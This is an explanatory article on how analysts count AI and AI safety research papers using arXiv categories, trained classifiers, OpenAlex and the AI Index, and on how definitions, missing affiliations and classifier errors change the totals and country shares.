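# Measuring AI and AI safety research output with arXiv data

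## How is an AI paper identified with arXiv data?

Analysts who want to know how much artificial intelligence research the world produces, and how much of it concerns safety, often start by counting papers. This is a form of bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations. Much of this work uses data from arXiv, an open online repository where a large share of machine learning research first appears. Many of the counts that people in policy cite come from the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also runs a public data project called the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Their methods for identifying AI papers differ.

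### arXiv and its categories

*Research paper overload* (Lemire, 2026) describes arXiv as a repository of papers with their metadata. Physicists started it in 1991, and mathematics and computer science followed gradually. It now also covers statistics, economics, electrical engineering, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own figure of 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Many of them are preprints, which are papers made public before, or without, formal peer review.

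Each arXiv record holds the paper itself plus its title, abstract, authors, dates and at least one category. A category is a subject label such as cs.LG (machine learning) or cs.CV (computer vision). The author picks one primary category at submission and may also list the paper in others, which is called cross-listing. Volunteer moderators with terminal degrees in their fields then check the content and the categories. They can move a paper to a different category, add or remove cross-lists, or reject the paper, but they do not peer-review it.

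According to arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*, cs.AI covers all of AI except vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems and language, which have their own categories. That leaves expert systems, theorem proving, knowledge representation, planning and the treatment of uncertainty. Counting only cs.AI papers therefore leaves out most of AI research by arXiv's own definition. The machine learning category is broad. It includes work on robustness, explanation and fairness, and arXiv also accepts it as a primary category for applications of machine learning.

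Machine learning researchers post preprints on arXiv because readers can see them for free, months before a journal or conference could publish them. They also post to claim credit for being first. Bryson (2026) compares an AI preprint to "a cheap patent for priority", which authors file before they know they are right. Once enough of a field posts, researchers who don't are at a disadvantage. By 2023, CSET's analysts were calling arXiv publication an emerging norm among AI researchers.

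Analysts use these records in three ways. They count the papers in chosen categories. They also treat the categories as expert labels and use them to train a classifier, a model that predicts from a paper's title and abstract whether it belongs to a subject. They then run the classifier on databases that lack such labels. Finally, they combine arXiv's papers with records from other sources to build larger collections.

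The main collection of that last kind is the Merged Academic Corpus, which CSET and ETO maintain. ETO's *Documentation* puts it at over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources: arXiv, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens and Papers with Code. The same paper often appears in several sources, so software removes duplicates. It treats two records as one article if they match on two of four fields (title, abstract, references and DOI, the standard identifier for publications), or on one of those plus the year or the authors' surnames. It also merges records from the same year with nearly identical text. If the sources give different years, the corpus keeps the earliest, so a paper posted to arXiv in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025 counts towards 2023.

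### Counting by category

Cross-listing makes even the simplest count ambiguous. Take six invented papers:

| Invented paper | Primary category | Cross-lists | Counted by the AI Index rule of 2021 | Counted by CSET's basic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | cs.CL | cs.AI, cs.LG | yes | yes |
| Image segmentation | cs.CV | none | yes | no |
| Game-playing program | cs.LG | cs.AI | yes | yes |
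| Robot grasping | cs.RO | cs.LG | yes | yes |
| Sorting telescope images | astro-ph.IM | cs.LG | no | yes |
| Bargaining software agents | cs.MA | none | no | yes |

Counting each AI category separately gives four papers in cs.LG, two in cs.AI and one each in cs.CL, cs.CV, cs.RO and cs.MA. These counts add up to ten, although there are only six papers, because some papers are in more than one category.

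*Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2021), a CSET paper first posted in February 2020, counts arXiv submissions from 2010 through 2019 in six AI subjects: artificial intelligence, language, vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. It merges cs.LG with stat.ML, the machine learning category in statistics, because arXiv cross-posts between the two automatically. The six counts sum to 134,023, about a quarter more than the 107,380 distinct papers, because a paper listed under several subjects is counted in each. Counting only primary categories gives 85,670.

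The last two columns of the table apply two definitions that have been used in practice. The AI Index of 2021 counted papers whose primary category was cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.CV, cs.NE (neural and evolutionary computing), cs.RO, cs.LG or stat.ML. The basic AI label that CSET has used to map research clusters covers papers with at least one of cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.MA and stat.ML, with separate labels for vision, language and robotics. The AI Index therefore includes papers listed only under vision, language, robotics or neural computing, which CSET's basic label leaves out. CSET's label includes multiagent work, as well as the astronomer's paper, which the AI Index excludes because machine learning is only a cross-list.

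The 2010–2019 figures give a rough estimate of how much this matters. The AI Index's rule gives 87,627 papers, which is the 85,670 with a primary category among the six, minus 985 in multiagent systems, plus 2,942 in neural and evolutionary computing. CSET's basic label gives at most 75,475, the sum of its category counts before removing overlap. At least 31,905 of the 107,380 papers, about 30%, therefore have a vision, language or robotics label but not the basic one, and an analyst who used the basic label alone would miss them.

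Including the neural and evolutionary computing category changes the count of AI papers very little. Dunham and colleagues found that 39% of papers with that primary category also appeared under one of their six subjects. Adding the rest would bring in about 1,800 papers, less than 2% of the total. The count depends far more on how cross-lists and the large applied subfields are treated.

### Training a classifier on the labels

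Databases such as Web of Science, a commercial index made up mostly of journal articles, don't use arXiv's categories, so analysts need another way to find AI papers in them. They have traditionally used lists of keywords, but someone has to choose the keywords. When the publisher Elsevier asked outside experts to review its list of AI terms, the experts could not agree on a common set.

Dunham and colleagues defined AI papers by the subjects that authors gave their papers on arXiv. They labeled each paper from 2010–2019 as AI-relevant if it had any of the six subjects, and not relevant otherwise. They set aside 10% of the papers for tuning and another 10% for testing. SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on scientific text, converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that reflects their content, and a classifier learned to predict the AI label from these numbers. The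 team trained one model for all six subjects together and others for single subjects, then ran the models on Web of Science.

Three measures describe how well such a model performs. Suppose a database holds 1,000 papers, 200 of them about AI, and the model selects 180, of which 150 are about AI. Precision is the share of selected papers that are about AI (150/180, or 0.83). Recall is the share of AI papers that the model selects (150/200, or 0.75). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (2 × 0.83 × 0.75 / (0.83 + 0.75), or 0.79), so it is low when either of them is low.

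A fourth quantity, the number of papers selected divided by the true number, is useful for counting. It equals recall divided by precision. In the example it is 0.75/0.83, or 0.9, which matches the 180 papers the classifier returns where it should return 200. A mediocre classifier can thus give a decent total if the papers it wrongly includes happen to offset the ones it misses, though some of the papers it selects will still be the wrong ones.

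On the arXiv papers held back for testing, the all-subjects model had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85, for an F1 of 0.84. The single-subject models had F1 scores of 0.86 for language, 0.84 for vision, 0.75 for robotics and only 0.59 for machine learning. The machine learning model found just 47% of the papers that carried the label, with a precision of 0.79, so a count based on it would be about 40% too low. Dunham and colleagues also tested a list of 100 keywords, which had an F1 of 0.55, and their adaptation of Elsevier's method, which had an F1 of 0.59. The keywords worked best on papers from 2019, the year CSET drew up the list, and steadily worse on earlier ones, because the field's vocabulary changes quickly.

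Dunham and colleagues had no labels to test against outside arXiv, so they could only check whether the results looked sensible, and mostly they did. The model for language-processing papers flagged 98–99% of the papers in three sets of language-processing proceedings, and no model flagged more than about 1% of the papers in Web of Science's physics category.

A plausible result may still be inaccurate, however, because precision depends on how common AI papers are in the collection. CSET later published test figures for a newer version of the classifier, which had a precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.87 on a set of 234,353 papers, 37,136 of them about AI. These figures imply that the model wrongly selected about 2% of the non-AI papers. In a collection where only 3.8% of papers concern AI, roughly the share in science as a whole around 2019, the same error rate would reduce precision to about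 0.63 and inflate the count by more than a third. The true effect is probably smaller, because the non-AI papers on arXiv are in mathematics, physics and other areas of computer science, which are easier to confuse with AI than a field like microbiology. Still, the published precision can't be assumed to hold for other databases.

### How the classifier compares with other methods

*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), a CSET study, compared four methods. Keyword search looked for 104 English and 35 Chinese terms in titles and abstracts. "Fields of study" scored each paper by its textual similarity to text from Wikipedia and the sources Wikipedia cites, and counted the paper if AI or machine learning was among its three best-matching subfields. The arXiv classifier was the newer version just mentioned. The Map of Science method grouped papers by citation links and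 counted every paper in a group if most of them appeared to be about AI.

They ran all four on about 1.45 million arXiv papers, on 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and on 72.6 million publications from CSET's merged corpus.

| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | F1 on arXiv | Share of conference papers found | AI papers found in merged corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 50% | 2.49 million |
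| Fields of study | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 44% | 2.72 million |
| Map of Science | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 76% | 1.73 million |
| arXiv classifier | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 81% | 2.71 million |

The classifier performed best on every test, but the tests somewhat favored it. It was trained on arXiv labels, and the arXiv test measures agreement with those labels. Its training data also included many of the conference papers. The Map of Science method used an earlier version of the same classifier, while keyword search had no such advantage. Even so, keyword search is hard to defend, because its carefully built list of terms missed half the papers at the field's top conferences.

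Fields of study and the arXiv classifier return almost the same total, about 2.7 million papers, but share only 56% of them. Five million publications count as AI under at least one of the four methods, and about 595,000 under all four. The choice of method also affects comparisons between countries, since 44% of the papers from keyword search had an author at a Chinese institution, compared with 35% of those from the Map of Science. Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the arXiv classifier for English text and keyword search for Chinese, because the classifier works only on English.

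The newer classifier replaced SciBERT with SPECTER, which is also pre-trained on the citations between papers. F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.88, but SPECTER probably accounts for little of the increase. When CSET's team later trained both models on the same sample of arXiv papers, SciBERT scored 0.87 and SPECTER 0.88. The larger change was in the training data, where the number of arXiv papers with AI labels had grown by 130%.

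### Labels from GPT instead of authors

All of this assumes that the authors' labels are correct. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) tested whether OpenAI's chat models could replace those labels. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers and asked them to classify each paper as AI or not. With the best prompts, GPT-4 agreed with the arXiv labels 94% of the time, but a model that rejected every paper would score 84% on CSET's test set. They then had GPT label about 76,000 papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue covering all of science, and trained a SPECTER classifier on those labels.

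On papers from the 13 conferences, the GPT-trained classifier reached 82% accuracy and the arXiv-trained one 73%. The arXiv-trained classifier had reached 81% the year before, and its accuracy probably fell because the set of papers had changed. The new set had about 51,000 papers, with only 64 from one of the large vision conferences.

The test counts every conference paper as AI, so its "accuracy" is recall, and a classifier that labelled every paper as AI would score 100%. The test therefore cannot show that GPT identifies AI papers better than their authors do. The GPT-trained model does tend to over-select: on its own test set, its recall was 0.92 and its precision 0.70, so it selected about 30% more papers than GPT had labelled as AI. Some papers at these venues are also not about AI. In the 2023 comparison, for example, the arXiv classifier rejected a measurement study of Silk Road,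 the anonymous online marketplace.

The gap between the two classifiers varied widely by conference. At AAAI, a general AI conference, they classified nearly the same share of papers as AI, 89% and 88%. At SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval, the GPT-trained model classified 59% of papers as AI and the arXiv-trained model 21%. Information retrieval has its own arXiv category, which CSET left out of its six, and more than half of the papers with that primary category in the 2010–2019 data were not also listed in any of the six. The arXiv-trained model learned to reject such papers because its training data labeled them as non-AI. Much of the nine-point average difference may therefore come from CSET's choice of categories, and some from the training papers, since the GPT-trained model's examples of non-AI work came from all of science and the arXiv-trained model's did not.

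Author labels are a reasonably good record of where researchers place their own work. They are less reliable for deciding what counts as AI, particularly at the edges of the field. GPT's labels do not settle that question either, because Toney-Wails and colleagues could judge GPT only by its agreement with the author labels, and they suspected that GPT-4 had memorised some of the arXiv data.

ETO still uses arXiv's labels. It runs separate SPECTER models for AI, vision, language and robotics on every article in the Merged Academic Corpus from 2010 onwards that has an English title or abstract. It then adds the AI tag to any article tagged for one of the other three fields, so "AI article" is a broader category in ETO's current tools than under CSET's old basic label. ETO's AI safety classifier can count only articles with the AI tag.

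## How much AI research is published?

The most widely cited count comes from the AI Index of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The latest edition, *AI Index Report 2026*, puts the total at about 258,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. This is no longer a count of arXiv papers, and the AI Index has changed its sources several times.

Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) counted arXiv papers directly. Under the seven-category rule described above, the total rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020. The report also used Microsoft Academic Graph, a broader catalogue that OpenAlex later succeeded. North America led East Asia and the Pacific in AI papers on arXiv in 2020, with 36.3% against 26.5%, but East Asia and the Pacific led in the journal papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, with 26.7% against 14.0%.

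### Sorting OpenAlex with the CSO Classifier

Since 2025 the AI Index has used OpenAlex, a database of over 260 million publications. OpenAlex uses a deep learning model to assign topics to each publication based on its title, abstract, journal and citations. The AI Index takes the English-language publications that OpenAlex places in computer science and runs another program, the CSO Classifier, on their titles and abstracts to find the ones about AI.

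CSO stands for Computer Science Ontology, a hierarchy of about 15,000 research topics that an algorithm built from 16 million publications. The version in use, from January 2025, has 2,369 topics related to AI. Stanford HAI's appendix describes three stages:

1. The classifier looks for direct mentions of topics in the title and abstract.
2. It looks for related topics with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers.
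3. It merges the two sets of topics, removes those that don't fit, and adds the broader topics above each one that remains.

*Ontology Extraction and Usage in the Scholarly Knowledge Domain* (2020) gives an example of the last stage: a paper tagged "neural networks" also receives the tags "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" and "computer science". A traffic forecasting paper that uses a neural network can therefore count as AI without mentioning AI.

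Unlike CSET's classifier, this one doesn't learn from authors' labels. Salatino, Osborne and colleagues (2021), in *The CSO Classifier*, tested it on hand-annotated articles and found that it did significantly better than the alternatives. But they tested the general tool. The AI Index has since adapted it to AI, and its appendix gives no precision or recall for the adapted version, so readers can't estimate how far classification errors raise or lower the total.

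Starting from computer science may also undercount AI research in fields such as the social sciences, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

The AI Index dates a publication by its most recent version, while ETO uses the earliest, so the two can count the same paper in different years.

### The 2026 figures

By this method, AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. They grew by 6.3% in 2024, down from 19.7% the year before. AI made up 40.9% of computer science publications in 2024, slightly less than the previous edition's figure of 41.8% for 2023. These figures imply that computer science publications in OpenAlex grew by about 8.5%, faster than AI publications. That would be surprising for 2024, and may be partly due to changes in OpenAlex's records.

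About 62,500 of the 2024 publications were in repositories such as arXiv. This figure differs from the number of AI papers on arXiv because many papers there also have a journal or conference version. The AI Index matches OpenAlex records to DBLP, a computer science bibliography, to tell journal articles from conference papers. Stanford HAI cautions that a lag may affect the latest year's venue figures, since papers often appear on arXiv before formal publication.

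The 2026 edition puts journals' share of the 2024 total at 62.8% in its text but at about 48% (124,000 of 258,000 publications) in its chart. The appendix does not explain the difference. The chart is probably the better guide because it is closer to the previous edition's 41.8% for 2023, but its bars add up to about 264,000, some 6,000 more than the stated total.

### Why the editions don't form one series

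The AI Index used data from CSET in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), after it used arXiv counts and before it used OpenAlex counts.

| Edition | Source | First count | Last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | arXiv categories | 5,478 (2015) | 34,736 (2020) |
| 2023 | CSET, English and Chinese | 200,000 (2010) | almost 500,000 (2021) |
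| 2024 | CSET, new sources and method | 88,000 (2010) | over 240,000 (2022) |
| 2025 | OpenAlex and CSO Classifier, English | 102,000 (2013) | 242,740 (2023) |
| 2026 | OpenAlex and CSO Classifier, English | 102,000 (2013) | 257,890 (2024) |

The figures in the last column do not form a consistent series. Read as one, they would show AI research growing fourteenfold between 2020 and 2021 and then halving in 2022, neither of which happened. Even between two editions that both used CSET data, the count for 2010 fell from 200,000 to 88,000 because CSET had changed its sources and its method. Stanford HAI described the resulting differences as slight.

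Growth rates are only meaningful within one edition, and they also depend on the source. The arXiv count grew by about 45% a year from 2015 to 2020, and the OpenAlex count grew by about 9% a year from 2013 to 2024. The periods differ, but part of the gap is probably because more researchers began posting their papers on arXiv, which raises the arXiv count even if the amount of research stays the same.

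The two OpenAlex editions give nearly the same total for 2023, but their breakdowns are harder to compare. The number of machine learning papers rose from about 184,000 in the 2025 edition (75.7% of AI publications) to 196,000 in the 2026 edition (76%). The 2026 edition reports machine learning's share as 37% because it divides by the sum of the topic labels on the chart, and one paper can have several labels. Academia's share drops from 84.9% to 68.1%, a larger change than one year of research is likely to produce.

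### Country shares and missing affiliations

The AI Index assigns publications to countries by their authors' institutions, and labels a publication "unknown" when OpenAlex has no usable affiliation for it. Unknown publications grew from 20.7% of the total for 2023 to 39.3% for 2024, which Stanford HAI says is probably due to changes in metadata coverage. The last two columns below show the shares recalculated without unknown publications.

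| Area | 2023, published | 2024, published | 2023, known only | 2024, known only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% | – | – |

China's share falls by more than five percentage points in a year in the published figures, but it does not change among publications with a known country. The US share rises slightly among those publications, although the 2026 edition reports a decline.

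The recalculation assumes that the unknown publications are spread across countries in the same way as the known ones. Without that assumption, China's share for 2024 could be anywhere from 17.8% to 57.0%, and the US share anywhere from 7.3% to 46.5%. The United States would match China only if its share of the unknown publications exceeded China's by about 27 percentage points, whereas China leads by 17 points among the known ones. It is therefore fairly certain that China is ahead of the United States, but unclear whether India or the United States ranks higher.

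There is some evidence that the gaps hide Chinese work in particular. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that OpenAlex links only 44% of articles in Chinese journals to an institution, although 68% have some affiliation text. The AI Index covers only English-language publications, so the 44% figure doesn't directly apply to it.

Affiliations can also be wrong. One OpenAlex record shown in the paper *OpenAlex* (2025) lists institutions from the funding section as affiliations, along with an apparently unrelated South Korean pharmaceutical company. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found errors in both databases and concluded that gaps in OpenAlex's affiliations matter more for absolute counts than for comparisons between institutions.

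Publications of unknown origin affect citation shares less than publication shares. They made up 20.7% of the 2023 total but received only 7.5% of the citations.

### Whole and fractional counting

Even with complete affiliations, analysts must decide how to credit a paper with authors in several countries. The AI Index uses whole counting, in which each country gets one full credit. OECD.AI, the AI policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also uses OpenAlex but offers fractional counts alongside the whole ones. Its *OpenAlex Methodological note* gives the example of a paper with four authors at US institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French institution:

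| Method | United States | China | France | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, and it favors countries whose researchers often collaborate with researchers abroad. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work a country did, if each author contributed equally.

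With whole counting, the country counts add up to more than the number of papers. The AI Index's shares nevertheless add up to exactly 100%, so they appear to be shares of all country credits, not of all papers. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) republishes CSET's current counts, which also use whole counting, and calculates the world total from the country figures. If it simply adds them up, the six-author paper counts three times, and a paper with no known country doesn't count at all.

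OECD.AI also defines AI differently from the AI Index. It counts papers that OpenAlex has tagged with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and includes work on language or vision only if it also has one of those tags. OECD.AI has affiliations for only about 51% of these papers.

OECD.AI's data also show a drop in 2024. In a note, OECD.AI attributes this to changes in how OpenAlex collects and processes records, including new data sources and formats, different document types and problems telling authors apart, and to outside factors that affected data availability. It describes most of these as one-time shifts or temporary breaks. The drop is therefore poor evidence that research declined, and the AI Index found 6.3% growth for the same year in the same database.

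### How definitions change the ranking

In the CSET brief *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) examined when China overtook the United States and the European Union in AI research. They compared the three regions' shares of the most-cited 1% of AI articles from each year between 2010 and 2019. They credited an article to a region only if it had no authors in the other two, so the six-author paper above would count for none of them. This rule had little effect, since only 4% of AI articles had authors in more than one country.

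Using CSET's original classifier, they found that the answer depends on the subfield:

| Field | China passes the EU | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Language processing | 2019 | not by 2019 |

Someone who looked only at AI as a whole would have missed the US lead in language processing, the subfield that has since produced large language models.

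Murdick and colleagues also compared three ways of identifying AI articles. The keyword method found 1.08 million, Elsevier's method 1.42 million and CSET's classifier 1.73 million. All three methods found the same 504,000 or so articles, which were 18.8% of the articles that at least one of them found. The overlap rose to 32% among the most-cited 1%. The definition that OECD.AI used at the time, based on Microsoft Academic Graph, returned 2.69 million articles, and only 32% of them matched CSET's.

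The choice of database moved the crossover years by one to three years. Databases cover different articles and record different citation counts for the same article. For example, Web of Science had fewer citations than Microsoft Academic Graph for 75% of the AI articles they shared. These differences change which articles reach the top 1%.

The largest disagreement was with the Allen Institute for AI, which had forecast that China would catch up with the United States in 2025, seven years later than Murdick and colleagues found. The two definitions of AI overlapped by only 29%, but this explains only part of the gap. The analyses also assigned 10% of articles to different countries and chose the most-cited 1% differently. The brief does not separate these effects.

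China's share also depends on the citation threshold. Murdick and colleagues found that the share generally grows as the threshold becomes less selective. The AI Index's figures for 2024 show the same pattern. China had more than twice as many AI publications as the United States, but 46 of the 100 most cited had US authors and 41 had Chinese authors.

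## What share of AI research concerns safety?

ETO has estimated that about 2% of AI research in English concerns safety. Counts at leading conferences put the share between 6% and 12% for 2025. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they are based on different definitions of safety and are shares of different bodies of research.

### ETO's definition

arXiv has no category for AI safety, so analysts can't use authors' labels to count it as they do for machine learning or robotics. ETO therefore wrote its own definition with subject experts at CSET. It covers research focused on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. A system that did well in the lab may meet unfamiliar data or malicious inputs once people use it.

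The definition ordinarily includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. ETO's guidance also shows where the boundary lies:

| Subject | Usually counted | Usually not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Methods for making a system follow utilitarian values | Arguments that utilitarianism is the better theory |
| Performance | Robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
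| Data | Bias in training data | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Side effects | Harm that follows directly from a system's actions | Wider effects, such as destabilized governments |
| Governance | Measures that change how deployed systems perform | Much public policy research |
| Security | Control of AI systems | Use of AI to prevent crime or detect intrusions |

ETO calls its definition of AI safety research "broad by design", but it usually excludes research agendas and studies of the safety field itself. A paper on explaining a medical image classifier's output would count, while a policy paper on preventing the loss of control over advanced AI might not. ETO's total therefore doesn't specifically measure work on long-term risks.

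### How the classifier works

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one as safety research or not. The articles came from AI research in general and from conferences, workshops and repositories likely to contain safety work. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of them, and their labels matched the ETO labels 75% of the time. This agreement is modest, because if 31% of the articles concerned safety (a figure derived below), two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree 57% of the time.

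ETO trained its classifier, which runs only on articles already tagged as AI, using weak supervision rather than directly on these labels. The team wrote 83 rough labeling rules, 69 based on keywords, text patterns or publication dates and 14 based on which group of similar articles a paper belongs to. About five rules applied to the average article. Software combined the rules' results into provisional labels for the training articles, most of which nobody had labeled by hand, and ETO trained a logistic regression model on those labels.

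On the validation set, the model had a precision of 73.1%, a recall of 79.8% and an F1 of 76.3%. If ETO split the hand-labeled articles proportionally, this set had about 420 articles, about 130 of them on safety. Sampling error alone would then make precision and recall uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

The scores also imply that the model matched the staff labels on about 85% of the validation articles, more often than two human readers matched each other. The definition therefore probably adds at least as much uncertainty as the model does.

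### Three releases of data

ETO published the first results in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) and updated them in *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025). In 2026 it refreshed the Research Almanac, its public tool for article counts by topic. The Almanac's country table gives no world total, but it lists 11,829 articles for the United States, a 21% share, which implies a total of about 56,000.

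| Period | Safety articles | Share of AI articles | US share | China's share | US share of top-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 2% | 40% | 12% | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | 30% | 12% | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | about 2.8% (implied) | 21% | 12% | 30% |

The 2.8% is a rough estimate. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of English-language AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, and the 56,000 safety articles are 2.8% of that. The earlier figures are rounded and could be as high as 2.5%, so it is unclear whether safety's share has risen much. But ETO reports that the number of safety articles roughly quadrupled both from 2017 to 2022 and from 2018 to 2023.

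All three releases probably undercount recent work. ETO warns that the latest two years in the Merged Academic Corpus may be significantly incomplete. Missing articles lower the totals, but they change safety's share only if safety articles reach the database faster or slower than other AI articles.

### Why did the US share fall?

The US share fell by almost half over the three releases, at least partly because the data changed. The United States had about 13,500 articles for 2018–2023 (30% of 45,000), but only 11,829 in the next release, which covers 2019–2024. The later period replaces 2018 with 2024, so if the records had otherwise stayed the same, the United States would have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. But the same release shows US output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

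At least 1,700 US articles have therefore almost certainly lost their country label or dropped out of the count. Including them would raise the US share from 21% to about 24%, so their absence accounts for a third of the fall from 30%.

Missing affiliations are a likely cause. ETO includes articles without a known affiliation in the world total but not in any country's count, so each missing affiliation lowers some country's share. In October 2025, ETO also changed how it identifies authors' organizations and updated its data sources.

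One of those sources, OpenAlex, also had gaps in its affiliation data after it rebuilt its database in late 2025. Najko reported in a discussion-group post, *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, that only about 6% of the articles Elsevier published in 2025 had affiliations in the new version. Those articles are too recent for ETO's table, but older records had gaps too. According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), the organization later restored institution identifiers for about 20 million works. It is unclear whether ETO's figures include these repairs.

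The rebuild probably came too late to explain the earlier fall from 40% to 30%, but preprints may have contributed to it. COMET (2026), a metadata project, produced the first open affiliation data for all of arXiv, covering papers up to December 2025. Before this data existed, a paper available only as a preprint was more likely to have no country recorded, and the newest papers are the least likely to have a journal or conference version yet.

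Missing data probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Gaps spread evenly across countries would leave the ratio of US to Chinese articles unchanged, but it fell from 3.3 in the first release to 1.7 in the third. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, so some of the change is probably real. To separate the two causes, analysts would need to know how many safety articles had no known country in each release.

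China's steady 12% is a share of only those articles with an English title or abstract. ETO has also lost access to many Chinese-language sources it once used, so China's share of all safety research could be considerably higher.

### How classifier errors affect the 2%

The false positive rate (here, the share of other AI articles wrongly selected) matters even more than it did for CSET's AI classifier, because safety articles are rarer. The following correction is a worked example, not an ETO estimate. Let *p* be the true share of safety articles, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The classifier finds *r* × *p* of all articles correctly and adds *f* × (1 − *p*) by mistake. Setting the sum equal to the observed share and solving for *p* gives:

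true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With ETO's recall of 79.8%, the results are:

| False positive rate | True share if 2% observed | True share if 2.8% observed | Correct selections if 2% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 51% |

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it would mean that about half the articles in ETO's count were not about safety.

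We can't tell from ETO's published precision which row is right, because safety articles were far more common in the validation set than in AI research as a whole. ETO reports an average F1 score of 82.5% across safety and non-safety articles. The safety score is 76.3%, so the non-safety score must be 88.7%. Together with the published precision and recall, this implies that about 31% of the validation articles concerned safety and that the classifier wrongly labeled about 13% of the others as safety research.

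A 13% false positive rate cannot hold for AI research in general, because the classifier would then select at least 13% of all AI articles, and it selects only 2–3%. The rate was most likely higher in ETO's labeled sample because the sample included many borderline papers from venues close to safety, while most AI papers are easier to rule out. The false positive rate across all AI articles must be below the 2–3% selected, but the published figures don't show how far below.

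Recall may also differ outside the validation set. ETO's change log shows no update to the safety classifier since the Almanac's launch in May 2023, and the classifier's keyword rules may miss newer terms. If recall fell to 60%, an observed share of 2% would imply a true share of 2.5% instead of 1.9%, assuming a false positive rate of 0.5%.

ETO could estimate its classifier's precision to within five percentage points by checking a random sample of about 400 of the articles the classifier selected.

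### Shares at conferences

Other analysts count papers at conferences, where the total is known and every paper has passed peer review. Their results also depend on how they define safety research and which method they use.

Safety's share of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, whose papers were not yet available. The shares come from a count of all 55,794 accepted papers, in which a language model read each title and abstract and classified the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general research.

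In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva applied a similar method to 69,290 main-track papers from ten machine learning, language and ethics conferences. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put work on the robustness and explanation of narrower models in a separate class. One language model screened all the papers, and a second kept only those in which safety was at least an equal goal. The two counts use models from the same family and nearly the same classes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

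In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The keywords include general terms for harm and risk, as well as terms for fairness, toxic language and factual accuracy. The researchers made some search terms more specific but did not check the matches by hand because there were too many papers.

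For its AI Index, Stanford HAI used keywords to identify papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. It found 1,521 such papers at six conferences in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers.

| Count | Conferences | Definition and method | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Narrow, language model | 0.3% (2019), 8.3% (2026) |
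| Silva | Ten machine learning, language and ethics conferences | Narrow, two language models | 0.5% (2020), 1.5% (2023), 4.0% (2024), 6.4% (2025) |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL conferences | Broad, keywords | about 9% (2022), about 12% (2025) |
| Stanford HAI | AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS | Responsible AI, keywords | about 8% at each (2025) |

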